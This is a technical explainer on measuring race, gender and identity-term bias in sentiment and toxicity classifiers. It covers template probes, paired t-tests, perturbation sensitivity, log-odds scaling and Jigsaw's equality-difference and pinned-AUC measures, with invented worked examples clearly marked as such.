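| Amazon | "It was a splendid show of [RACE] heritage." | Equal numbers of negative, neutral and positive | 3,300 |
| NS-Prompts | "A [RACE] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons…" | All neutral | 48,840 |
| Regard | "[PERSON OF A RACE] was a pimp." | 44% negative, 22% neutral, 35% positive | 5,555 |

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned ten language models to label sentences as negative, neutral or positive. They trained each model five times with different random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance. The models came from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families and ranged from 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

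Their measure is based on false positives. The negative-sentiment false positive rate for a group is the share of its positive and neutral sentences that the model wrongly labels negative. The gap for group g compares that rate with the average over the six groups:

gap(g) = FPR(g) − mean FPR of all six groups.

Suppose a model wrongly labels 18% of the sentences about one group as negative, and the average across the groups is 10%. That group's gap is +8 percentage points. This gap is a signed, per-group version of a common measure, the false positive equality difference. Kohankhaki and colleagues computed a second gap in the same way for negative and neutral sentences wrongly labeled positive. If a group's first gap is above zero and its second is below zero, the model classifies sentences about that group too negatively.

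Text that named White people showed this pattern:

| Template set | White text wrongly labeled negative | White text wrongly labeled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Significantly more than average in most models | Significantly less than average in all models |
| NS-Prompts | More than average in RoBERTa and Llama 2, near average in the others | Significantly less than average in all models |
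| Regard | More than average in many models, but by less than with Amazon | Less than average in many models, again by less |

The shortage of positive errors is the more consistent result. When the team ranked the six groups for each model and template set, the White group came first or last in every ranking for positive errors, but in only 58% of those for negative errors. The gaps for text about African Americans were often similar to those for text about White people, especially with the Regard templates.

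A second experiment tested whether fine-tuning had caused the pattern. The team prompted six models (OPT 6.7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) for the sentiment of the Amazon sentences. They did this with and without nine worked examples, and also asked every model except OPT to reason before answering. The results were noisier, but in most settings White and African American text again had more negative errors and fewer positive errors than average. Fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

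The effect may be weaker in newer models. For negative errors, the difference between the highest and lowest groups averaged 20.7 percentage points in Llama 2 13B but only 2.0 in Llama 3 8B. The drop for positive errors was smaller, from 14.3 points to 8.9. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current classifiers.

### Is the gap an artifact or a bias?

Kohankhaki and colleagues attribute the models' errors to markedness, not to bias against White people. In linguistics, markedness refers to the habit of stating some characteristics and leaving others to be assumed. A group is marked when writers usually name it, as in "female CEO", and unmarked when they usually don't, as when they call a male CEO just a "CEO". White people are mostly unmarked in English text from the internet, so a template that says "a White cartoonist" is unusual compared with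 the text the models learned from, which may cause errors.

Results for other unmarked groups give this some support. When the team ran the prompted models on Amazon templates for sexuality and gender, sentences naming heterosexual people showed a similar pattern. Sentences naming men did too, though fewer of those gaps were statistically significant.

However, Kohankhaki and colleagues describe the explanation as an untested conjecture. A proper test would probably require training a language model from scratch on text that names every group with equal consistency, then rerunning the same templates. If markedness is the cause, the gaps should shrink. Such a dataset would be hard to build and the training would be expensive, so they leave the experiment to future work. They also mention two earlier studies that identified people's groups without naming them in the text and found no such pattern.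 One of those studies used chest X-rays, so it is weak evidence of how models process sentences.

Markedness also doesn't obviously explain why the errors lean negative, since unfamiliar wording could cause errors in either direction. Nor does it explain why text about African Americans, a marked group, had similar gaps. The number of fillers could matter too. The sentence counts imply that the White and Asian groups had only one filler each, while the others had two or three. A result based on one word is more likely to be extreme than an average over several, and "white" has many senses unrelated to people. But the Asian group's gaps were less consistent, even though it also had one filler.

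Part of the gap may also be real. If writers mention that someone is White mainly when race is the subject, many of those sentences will be about racism or conflict, and a model could learn to treat the word as a negative sign. Hutchinson and colleagues found a comparable pattern for mental illness. Of 4,889 online comments that mentioned it, 21% were labeled toxic, compared with 8% of the whole dataset, and words about guns, homelessness and drugs were unusually common in them. Such an association would also explain the similar results for African Americans, which unfamiliar wording does not. Checking for it with "White" would require examining the contexts in which the word appears in the training text.

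If the association is real, it could affect anyone who writes "as a White woman, I…", so dismissing it as a measurement error would be wrong. But it would be weak evidence of how the classifier treats White people in the far larger amount of text that doesn't mention their race. In either case, it is safe to draw conclusions only about sentences that contain the word "White".

### Control fillers

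A few extra fillers can narrow down the explanations. Suppose the tester adds some to the restaurant probe, and the invented classifier gives these positive scores for "The [FILLER] restaurant opened on Monday."

| Type of filler | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| European | Italian 0.74, French 0.76, Greek 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Latin American | Mexican 0.58, Peruvian 0.68, Cuban 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Unmarked (slot left empty) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
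| Neutral | corner 0.72 | 0.72 |

Averaging over several fillers per group reduces the influence of any one word's quirks. The original swap of "Italian" for "Mexican" gave a difference of 0.16, but the two group averages differ by only 0.09. The choice of filler matters as much with real classifiers. In the "I hate [NAME]" example from Prabhakaran and colleagues, the toxicity score for Justin Timberlake was 0.21 above Rihanna's but only 0.10 above Katy Perry's, so a comparison of one man with one woman could have given either number. Averaging can't remove a confound that the whole group shares, however. If every Black name on a list splits into several tokens and every White name is a single token, adding more names of the same kind won't help.

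In the table, the highest and lowest scores within each group differ by 0.10, slightly more than the 0.09 gap between the group averages. A single swap could have given anything from −0.02 to 0.18, depending on which European and Latin American fillers the tester picked, which is a good reason to treat the 0.09 cautiously. A gap much larger than the spread is more convincing. In the survey by Crabtree and colleagues, for example, respondents' ideas about class varied a lot from name to name, but most Black names still ranked below most White ones. Even a gap like that could be caused by a confound that the group shares. A gap smaller than the spread may still be a real difference in averages, but three fillers per group are too few to establish it.

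Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest also testing an unmarked version of the sentence, such as "a CEO" beside "a White CEO". In the restaurant example, the sentence with no nationality scores 0.73. "Italian" barely changes that score, while "Mexican" lowers it by 0.15, so the difference between the two comes almost entirely from "Mexican". The unmarked version can also reveal a penalty that a comparison of two groups would miss. If "a White CEO" and "a Black CEO" both scored 0.60 and "a CEO" scored 0.70, the classifier would be treating the two groups alike but lowering the score whenever the sentence mentions race.

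What the unmarked version can't do is correct the gap between two groups. Writing ∅ for the empty slot,

[f(t, a) − f(t, ∅)] − [f(t, b) − f(t, ∅)] = f(t, a) − f(t, b).

The baseline cancels out when two groups are compared, so any distortion from naming an unmarked group remains. The unmarked sentence doesn't refer only to the unmarked group either, since "a CEO" can be anyone. The tester also has to know which group the model treats as the default, which depends on training text that developers rarely publish.

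**Neutral fillers.** Adding any word makes a sentence longer and more specific, which might change the score regardless of what the word means. A neutral filler such as "corner" tests for this. Hutchinson and colleagues report that Perspective API gave "I am a person" a toxicity score of 0.08, "I am a tall person" 0.03, and "I am a deaf person" 0.44. Adding a description is therefore not enough to raise the score. But the comparison with "tall" doesn't show whether the classifier is responding to deafness or to any mention of a disability or an identity, and the two words may also differ in frequency.

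To test for unfamiliarity, the tester can use a made-up word, as HolisticBias does, or a literal placeholder such as "[RACE]", which Kohankhaki and colleagues propose. If a made-up word lowers the score as much as "White" does, unfamiliar wording becomes a more plausible explanation for the drop. The comparison is rough because a made-up word is much less familiar to a model than an unusual phrase like "a White cartoonist", and the two may cause errors for different reasons. Smith and colleagues found that the language model GPT-2 assigned far lower probabilities to sentences with made-up words than to sentences with real descriptors.

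## Comparing scores between paired sentences

A tester can compare the scores of paired sentences even when nobody knows the correct score for either one. Suppose a system rates the anger in "My daughter feels furious" at 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. "My son feels furious" expresses the same anger, so its score should be about the same. A difference suggests that changing "daughter" to "son" affected the score.

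### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

The best-known set of such pairs is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad introduced in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. Seven of its eleven templates have slots for a person and an emotion word, as in "The conversation with [PERSON] was [EMOTION]". The other four, such as "I saw [PERSON] in the market", express no emotion.

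The person slot takes 60 fillers. Forty are first names, ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men. The other twenty form ten matched pairs, such as "my sister" and "my brother". The emotion slot takes 20 words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. Each emotional template produces 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences and each neutral one produces 60, for a total of 8,640 across all templates.

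Fifty teams ran their systems on these sentences as part of a 2018 competition, SemEval-2018 Task 1. Four of its tasks involved rating the intensity of anger, fear, joy and sadness in tweets, and a fifth involved rating valence, meaning how positive the writer feels. The teams made 219 submissions across the five tasks. They learned the purpose of the extra sentences only after the competition, so they had little chance to tune their systems for this test.

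Filling the emotion slot in seven templates with each of 20 emotion words gives 140 templates, such as "[PERSON] feels furious", in which only the person varies. The four neutral templates bring the total to 144. For gender, Kiritchenko and Mohammad made eleven comparisons per template, one for each of the ten matched pairs and one between the average scores for the 20 female names and the 20 male names. That gives 11 × 144 = 1,584 pairs of scores. Phrases like "my sister" don't indicate race, so for race they made only one comparison per template, between the average scores for African American and European American names, which gives 144 pairs.

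### The paired test and its correction

For each submission, Kiritchenko and Mohammad used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was distinguishable from zero. If d is the average of the differences, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of pairs, the test computes

t = d / (s / √n).

A t far from zero gives a small p-value, which is the probability of getting a t at least that far from zero if the true average difference were zero.

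Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran 438 of these tests, one for gender and one for race on each submission. At the usual significance level of 0.05, about 22 would be significant by chance if no system had a real difference. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A submission's score difference counted as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001. This keeps the chance of one or more false positives among the 438 tests at 5% or less.

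Here is how many submissions fell into each group:

| Task | No significant gender difference | Higher for female | Higher for male | No significant race difference | Higher for African American | Higher for European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
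| Valence | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

About 75% of the submitted systems gave significantly different scores by gender on the emotion tasks, and 86% did on valence. Differences by race were even more common. Most systems gave sentences with African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and lower scores for joy and valence, which matches a common stereotype.

The differences were mostly small. Among submissions with a significant gender difference, the average difference was at most 0.03 in either direction. The largest difference for a single pair was 0.34. That figure seems to exclude one very poor system, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad omitted from their plots and whose differences ranged from −1 to 1.

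The race differences were even smaller, but this doesn't show that the systems were less sensitive to race than to gender. Each race comparison averages scores over 20 names on each side, so the quirks of individual names mostly cancel out. But ten of every eleven gender comparisons use just one phrase on each side.

### Why larger differences can fail the test

On the four emotion tasks, submissions with no significant gender difference had larger score differences within individual sentence pairs than submissions with a significant one. For anger, the nonsignificant group scored the female version an average of 0.042 higher in pairs where it scored higher, and 0.043 lower in pairs where it scored lower. In the group that gave significantly higher scores to female sentences, those averages were only 0.019 and 0.014.

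The formula for t explains why. Differences in opposite directions cancel in the average d, and they also increase the standard deviation s. Two invented systems show the effect:

| System | Average difference | Standard deviation | t with 1,584 pairs | t with 44 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.010 | 0.02 | 19.9 | 3.3 |
| Erratic | 0.002 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Needed for significance | | | about 3.9 | about 4.2 |

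The erratic system's score typically changes by about 0.04 when the gender changes, but it falls almost as often as it rises. The steady system's score changes much less but usually in the same direction, so that system easily fails the test. A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't mean a system ignores gender. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that most of the submissions without a significant difference also did badly on ordinary tweets, which suggests that many were just erratic.

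The last column of the table shows the results when Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated the gender analysis on the neutral templates alone. Only 29 of the 219 submissions had a significant difference, compared with 167 on the full set. Yet the average differences were about as large as before, and often slightly larger. The number of pairs, however, fell from 1,584 to 44, a factor of 36, so t falls by a factor of 6 if the average and the standard deviation stay the same. That is enough for the steady system to pass the test without being any fairer.

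With enough pairs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) tested RoBERTa-based sentiment classifiers for bias on seven attributes. Nationality had the smallest effects, but for one classifier its p-value was still about 10⁻¹⁴. The researchers point out that a significance test doesn't measure how large a difference is. The 1,584 pairs also contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would, because pairs from the same template tend to give similar results.

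Along with the p-value, the tester should report the average difference with its sign, the spread of the individual differences and the number of pairs. The average shows whether the system favors one group. The spread shows how much a single person's score could depend on the wording. Whether an average difference of 0.03 matters depends on how people use the scores. It could change the order in which a company answers customer complaints, but it would change a yes-or-no label only for texts within about 0.03 of the threshold.

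The test also doesn't identify what causes the score differences. Kiritchenko and Mohammad trained a simple baseline on individual words from the competition's tweets, without any outside language resources. It too had small gender and race differences, so some of the bias must have come from the tweets. The other systems had additional possible sources of bias, such as word embeddings and emotion dictionaries.

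Researchers still use the corpus. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists it as a benchmark but describes it as a stress test that does not represent the population. In *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025), all the language models tested gave marginally higher emotional intensities to sentences about women. The results for race varied by model. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave higher intensities to sentences with European American names, while Phi-3.5 gave slightly higher ones to sentences with African American names for every emotion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave sentences with African American names higher scores for anger and fear but lower scores for joy and sadness.

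### Perturbation sensitivity analysis

Hand-written templates are shorter and simpler than many real comments. Prabhakaran and colleagues, who scored the "I hate [NAME]" sentences, made their templates from real comments instead. Their method, perturbation sensitivity analysis, needs no labeled data. It takes comments that contain a pronoun such as "he" or "her", replaces one pronoun in each comment with each name on a list, and scores the original and all the new versions.

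They chose pronouns because most languages have only a few, which makes them easy to find. Searching for comments that already contained certain names would have biased the sample toward the cultures and topics associated with those names.

The method has four measures. Let f(x) be the score of the original comment and f(xₙ) the score after name n replaces the pronoun.

- **ScoreSens**, calculated for one name, is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments.
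- **ScoreDev** is the standard deviation of a comment's scores across the names, averaged over all comments.
- **ScoreRange** is a comment's highest score minus its lowest across the names, averaged over all comments.
- **LabelDist** compares the set of comments labeled toxic in their original form, A, with the set labeled toxic when name n is in place, Bₙ. It is the average over all names of 1 − |A ∩ Bₙ| / |A ∪ Bₙ|, a quantity known as the Jaccard distance.

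Suppose an invented toxicity classifier gives these scores to four comments:

| Comment | Pronoun | Name 1 | Name 2 | Name 3 | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I saw her speak last night. | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.024 | 0.06 |
| He should just give up. | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.065 | 0.16 |
| She has no idea what she's doing. | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.049 | 0.12 |
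| He is a disgusting idiot. | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.008 | 0.02 |

For Name 1, the changes from the pronoun version are +0.02, +0.06, −0.01 and +0.01, so its ScoreSens is 0.08/4 = 0.02. ScoreSens is −0.025 for Name 2 and +0.065 for Name 3. ScoreDev is the average of the standard deviations, 0.037, and ScoreRange is the average of the ranges, 0.09.

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the third and fourth original comments toxic. With Name 1 it also labels the second one toxic, so the two sets share two comments out of three, and the distance is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Name 3 gives the same result. With Name 2 it labels only the fourth comment toxic, so the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. LabelDist is the average of these three distances, 0.39. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier would label only the fourth comment toxic whatever the name, and LabelDist would be 0.

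ScoreSens has a sign, so it shows whether a name raises or lowers the score, but increases in some comments can cancel decreases in others. It also includes the effect of replacing a vague "he" with any name. ScoreDev and ScoreRange exclude that effect by comparing the names only with each other, but they don't show which name scores higher. Adding names to the list can raise ScoreRange but never lower it, so its values for lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

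### What the method found in real comments

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to comments from four sources: Facebook posts by politicians, Facebook posts by other public figures, Reddit, and the fitness site Fitocracy. They took 1,000 comments of at most 50 words from each source, balanced between male and female pronouns. They used the names of controversial public figures, whom they chose by how often people edited their Wikipedia pages. They expected these names to carry strong associations, so the results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary name.

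| Measure | Facebook, politicians | Facebook, public figures | Reddit | Fitocracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreDev, toxicity | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| ScoreDev, sentiment | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| ScoreRange, toxicity | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| ScoreRange, sentiment | 0.360 | 0.420 | 0.376 | 0.364 |

On a common scale, the sentiment model is about 1.7 times as sensitive as the toxicity model. Sentiment scores run from −1 to 1 and toxicity scores only from 0 to 1, so the sentiment model's sensitivity figures should be halved before comparing the models. Without this adjustment, the sentiment model looks more than three times as sensitive.

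On Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Politicians and actors tended to get higher toxicity scores than musicians and athletes.

The effect on labels was larger than one would expect from these averages. LabelDist was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labeled toxic changed label when a name replaced the pronoun. The Jaccard distance ignores comments labeled non-toxic both before and after the swap, so these are not percentages of all comments. Suppose the classifier labels 50 of 1,000 comments toxic before the swap and 50 after it, with 40 in common. LabelDist is then 1 − 40/60 = 0.33, although only 20 of the 1,000 comments changed label.

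This may also explain why LabelDist stayed high at high thresholds, even though names affected the scores of very toxic comments less than those of milder ones. Few comments reach a high threshold, so a handful of changes affects a large share of them.

The method assumes that the name shouldn't affect the score, but this assumption fails for comments like "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". Prabhakaran and colleagues accept this but argue that trends across a collection of comments still indicate bias, provided the comments are varied. Their argument is reasonable if such comparisons are rare. It is less convincing for a list of controversial people, because a name can also turn a vague comment into a specific accusation that is plausible for one person and absurd for another. Reading the comments with the largest score ranges would show how often this happens.

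### Scores and log-odds

A difference of 0.10 doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale from 0 to 1. When a classifier adds up evidence and converts the total to a score p, the total is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a filler adds 0.49 to the total in three different templates:

| Score before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Score after | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
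| 0.05 | −2.94 | −2.45 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 3.43 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The filler contributes the same evidence each time, but it changes the score six times as much in the middle of the range as near the top. Someone looking only at scores might conclude that the filler matters in the second template but hardly at all in the third. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* about experiments that replace a language model's internal values, where adding 2 to the total for an answer can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

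The choice of scale can change which of two effects is larger. In the "I hate [NAME]" example, the toxicity scores are 0.69 for Rihanna, 0.80 for Katy Perry and 0.90 for Justin Timberlake. The gap between Rihanna and Perry is slightly larger than the gap between Perry and Timberlake in raw scores (0.11 against 0.10), but smaller in log-odds (0.59 against 0.81).

Log-odds are especially useful when most scores are close to 0 or 1. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) studied how three open language models judge whether an action is acceptable. In 59% of the test items, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1, so it barely changed even when the log-odds changed considerably. Shi therefore added up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms, did the same for the negative answers, and took the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. Testers can get a score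 this way from any prompted model whose word probabilities they can see.

Log-odds can also exaggerate small differences in probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of how a language model handles conflicting instructions, uses the example of 99% and 99.9999%. The probabilities differ by about 0.01, but the log-odds rise from 4.6 to 13.8. That difference matters to a researcher measuring how strongly a model is pushed toward an answer, but it has no effect on a website with a threshold of 0.8, since both scores are above it. Rounding is another problem. If a service reports scores to two decimals, 0.99 can stand for anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which covers log-odds from 4.2 to 5.3. A reported score of 1.00 has no finite log-odds.

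The right scale depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Purpose | What to report |
|---|---|
| Finding out how a filler affects scores that people read or use for ranking | Differences in score |
| Comparing a filler's effect in templates with very different starting scores | Differences in log-odds |
| Estimating how many texts a site would treat differently | Changed labels in each direction, at the site's own threshold |

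Labels alone are a poor basis for judging what a classifier responds to, because changing a word changes the label only if it moves the score across the threshold. But labels are often what users experience. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend using at least one measure based on probabilities and one based on labels, and optionally a significance test. They also advise using a signed measure. Garg and colleagues reported the score gap between swapped sentences but penalized differences in log-odds during training.

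### When a model returns only a label

When a language model answers only "positive", "negative" or "neutral", the simplest method is to count the changed labels in each direction. Suppose replacing "Italian" with "Mexican" in 200 restaurant templates makes the label more negative in 12, more positive in 3 and leaves it the same in 185. If the swap had no consistent effect, the 15 changes would be like 15 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would then have a probability of about 0.035, so this is moderate evidence of a negative effect. A tester running many such tests would need to correct for their number here too.

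With many fillers, the tester can measure how much the labels vary. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. They asked seven models, in six languages, for the sentiment toward the politician and collected nearly 25 million answers. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Aya-Expanse-32B, Mistral-7B, and two sizes each of Qwen and Llama 3.

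The measure is the entropy of the labels each sentence gets across the different names, averaged over all sentences. If a share pₖ of the names gets label k, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ. It is zero when every name gets the same label. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0.72 when 80% of the names get "neutral" and 20% get "negative".

Every combination of model and language gave inconsistent labels. Entropy doesn't measure whether labels are more positive or more negative, so Elbouanani and colleagues also compared average sentiment by party. The models were more positive about left-wing and centrist politicians and more negative about right-wing and far-right ones. Larger models had stronger biases.

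The study also accounted for names that carry legitimate meaning. It excluded sentences that a swap would make false or ungrammatical, such as one that calls the person "US President". It then repeated the experiment with made-up names that matched each politician's gender, birth year and country. The labels became more consistent and most of the political pattern disappeared, so the models had been responding mainly to who the politicians were. Some differences remained, including slightly more positive labels for women's names.

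If labels aren't precise enough, the tester can try to recover the hidden score. Some services return log probabilities for the words a model produces, but this option is becoming harder to rely on. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the feature doesn't work with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

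Another option is to ask the same question many times and use the share of "positive" answers as the score, an approach that *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes for models whose probabilities are not available. This takes many queries. With 100 answers per sentence and a true share near 0.5, the difference between two sentences has a standard error of about 0.07, so the 0.16 gap in the restaurant example would be only just distinguishable from sampling noise. With 1,000 answers per sentence, the standard error falls to about 0.02.

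Repetition works only if the model picks its words partly at random, which users normally control with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model should give its most likely answer every time. Some models don't allow a temperature of zero. AWS's page *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature accepted by that Anthropic model, which was released in June 2026. Anyone probing that model has to repeat each query even to find the usual label.

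A third method needs fewer queries. Some services let users add a constant, called a logit bias, to the model's internal total for a chosen word. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to test whether a hidden score reaches a threshold t. It restricts the model to two one-word answers and adds −ln(t / (1 − t)) to the total for the positive one. The model then gives the positive answer exactly when its score is at least t. For a threshold of 0.7, the constant is −0.85.

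Plaud and colleagues make only one query per text because they want to evaluate a classifier over a whole dataset. For a template probe, the tester can vary the constant until the answer changes, halving the remaining interval each time. Seven queries narrow a score to within 0.01. The constant at which the answer changes is the log-odds with the sign reversed, so the method measures filler effects directly on the log-odds scale. If the restaurant classifier worked this way, its answer would change at −1.05 with "Italian" and at −0.32 with "Mexican", an effect of about 0.72 before rounding. The method depends on the model always choosing the answer with the higher total, so it can't be used on a model that accepts only a temperature of 1.0.

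## Comparing error rates when each sentence has a correct label

If every sentence in a probe has a correct label, the tester can count the classifier's mistakes, whereas a gap between two scores doesn't show which one is wrong. For a toxicity classifier, the false positive rate is the share of non-toxic sentences that it labels toxic, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic sentences that it misses. Calculating both rates for each filler shows which words lead the classifier to flag non-toxic sentences or miss toxic ones.

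### The model that misjudged "I am a gay man"

Researchers at Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective API, used this method to investigate a faulty toxicity model of their own. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had labeled each comment as toxic or non-toxic. Early versions of the model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

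The team suspected the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. For "homosexual" the figures were 0.8% and 0.2%, while for "white" they were closer, at 0.9% and 0.7%. About 9.6% of the comments in a test set from the same source were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), so a model that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than not.

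Word counts can't show what a model has learned. To test that, the team wrote toxic and non-toxic templates and filled them with 50 identity terms, producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For example, "I am [IDENTITY]" is non-toxic whatever the term, and "I hate all [IDENTITY]" is toxic. Every term appeared in the same templates, so any difference in error rates between terms had to come from the terms themselves.

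### Equality differences

Dixon and colleagues summarized the error rates with two sums. FPR is the false positive rate across all the template sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate for sentences containing the term t. FNR and FNRₜ are the corresponding false negative rates.

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over every term t

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|, summed over every term t

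Both sums are zero if the classifier makes each kind of error equally often for every term. Suppose an invented classifier has these error rates on 100 toxic and 100 non-toxic sentences per term:

| Term | FPR, threshold 0.5 | FNR, threshold 0.5 | FPR, threshold 0.8 | FNR, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| deaf | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Canadian | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
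| All three | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| **Equality difference** | **0.32** | **0.08** | **0.06** | **0.24** |

At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive equality difference is 0.16 + 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.32. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts it to 0.06, which makes the classifier look much fairer. But the false negative equality difference triples, because the classifier misses far more abuse of deaf people and Canadians than of gay people. Reports should therefore give both measures and the threshold. Dixon and colleagues chose the threshold at which each model's two error rates were equal on ordinary comments.

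The sum also grows with the number of terms. Adding three more terms with the same false positive rates would double it from 0.32 to 0.64, although the classifier would be no less fair. Dividing by the number of terms corrects for this, but the average still doesn't show which term is worst. False positive rates of 0.24, 0.24 and 0.00 would also give a sum of 0.32, but the term furthest from the overall rate would then be the one with no false positives. Reports therefore need to give the rate for each term next to the sum.

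### Pinned AUC

Some sites sort comments for review by toxicity score without applying a threshold. For these sites, Dixon and colleagues wanted a measure based on how a classifier ranks texts. The usual measure is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random scores.

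Calculating AUC separately for each term can miss a serious bias. In a simulated example, comments contain the word "tall", "average" or "short", and the classifier gives much higher scores to all "short" comments, toxic or not. Among the "short" comments, the toxic ones still usually score higher, so the AUC is 0.93, the same as for the other two words. When all the comments are pooled, however, harmless "short" comments outscore many toxic "tall" comments, and the overall AUC drops to 0.79. The drop is evidence of a problem, but it isn't possible to tell from the overall AUC alone which word is responsible.

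Pinned AUC combines the two approaches. For each term, the tester mixes texts containing the term with an equal number drawn at random from the whole collection, then calculates the AUC on this mixture. The result is 0.84 for "tall" and "average" but 0.79 for "short", which identifies "short" as the problem.

### Repairing the model

After linking the imbalance in the training data to a pattern of errors, the team tried to correct the imbalance. They added 4,620 texts from Wikipedia articles that contained the overrepresented terms and were almost certainly harmless. Raters checked 1,000 article texts and found 99.5% of them non-toxic. Toxic comments tend to be short, so the team balanced the data separately for short and long comments. They gave a control model 4,620 randomly chosen article texts instead, to check whether any extra data would have helped. The team trained each version ten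 times.

| Measure | Original | Repaired | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| Equality difference, pinned AUC | 6.37 | 4.07 | 6.84 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |

The first row can't be for a single model, because 50 differences of at most 1 can't total 74. The figures are probably sums over the ten training runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 0.15 on average in the original model and 0.11 in the repaired one.

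The repair reduced the false positive equality difference by 29% and hardly affected performance on ordinary comments. The control model did slightly worse than the original, so the improvement came from the content of the added texts, not their number. Changing the cause suggested by the word counts weakened the behavior measured by the probe, which is stronger evidence for that cause than the counts or the probe could have given alone. Most of the difference remained, though, so either the added texts didn't fully correct the imbalance or it wasn't the only cause.

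Adding only harmless texts risked making the model miss abuse containing the same terms. The false negative equality difference fell, which means the rate of missed abuse varied less between terms. But this measure would not detect a rise in missed abuse that affected all the terms equally.

### The measures that replaced pinned AUC

Two years later, the Jigsaw team reported in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) that pinned AUC works only if every term has the same proportion of toxic texts. They deleted half of the non-toxic "gay" sentences from the template set, and the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for the first version of Perspective's toxicity model. The model appeared less biased even though it hadn't changed.

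Pinned AUC is a weighted average of four comparisons between toxic and non-toxic texts: one within the random sample, one within the texts containing the term, and two between the sample and those texts. With balanced data, each has a weight of 25%. The bias against "gay" shows up mainly in the comparison of non-toxic "gay" sentences with toxic sentences from the sample, and the deletion reduces the weight of that comparison to 17%.

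Template sets are easy to balance, unlike real comments. Hartmann and colleagues still used pinned AUC to audit commercial moderation services, after balancing the data for each group.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed reporting three AUCs separately:

| Measure | Texts compared | What a low value means |
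|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and non-toxic texts with the term | The classifier struggles to separate the two when the term is present. |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Toxic texts without the term and non-toxic texts with it | False positives are likely for the term. |
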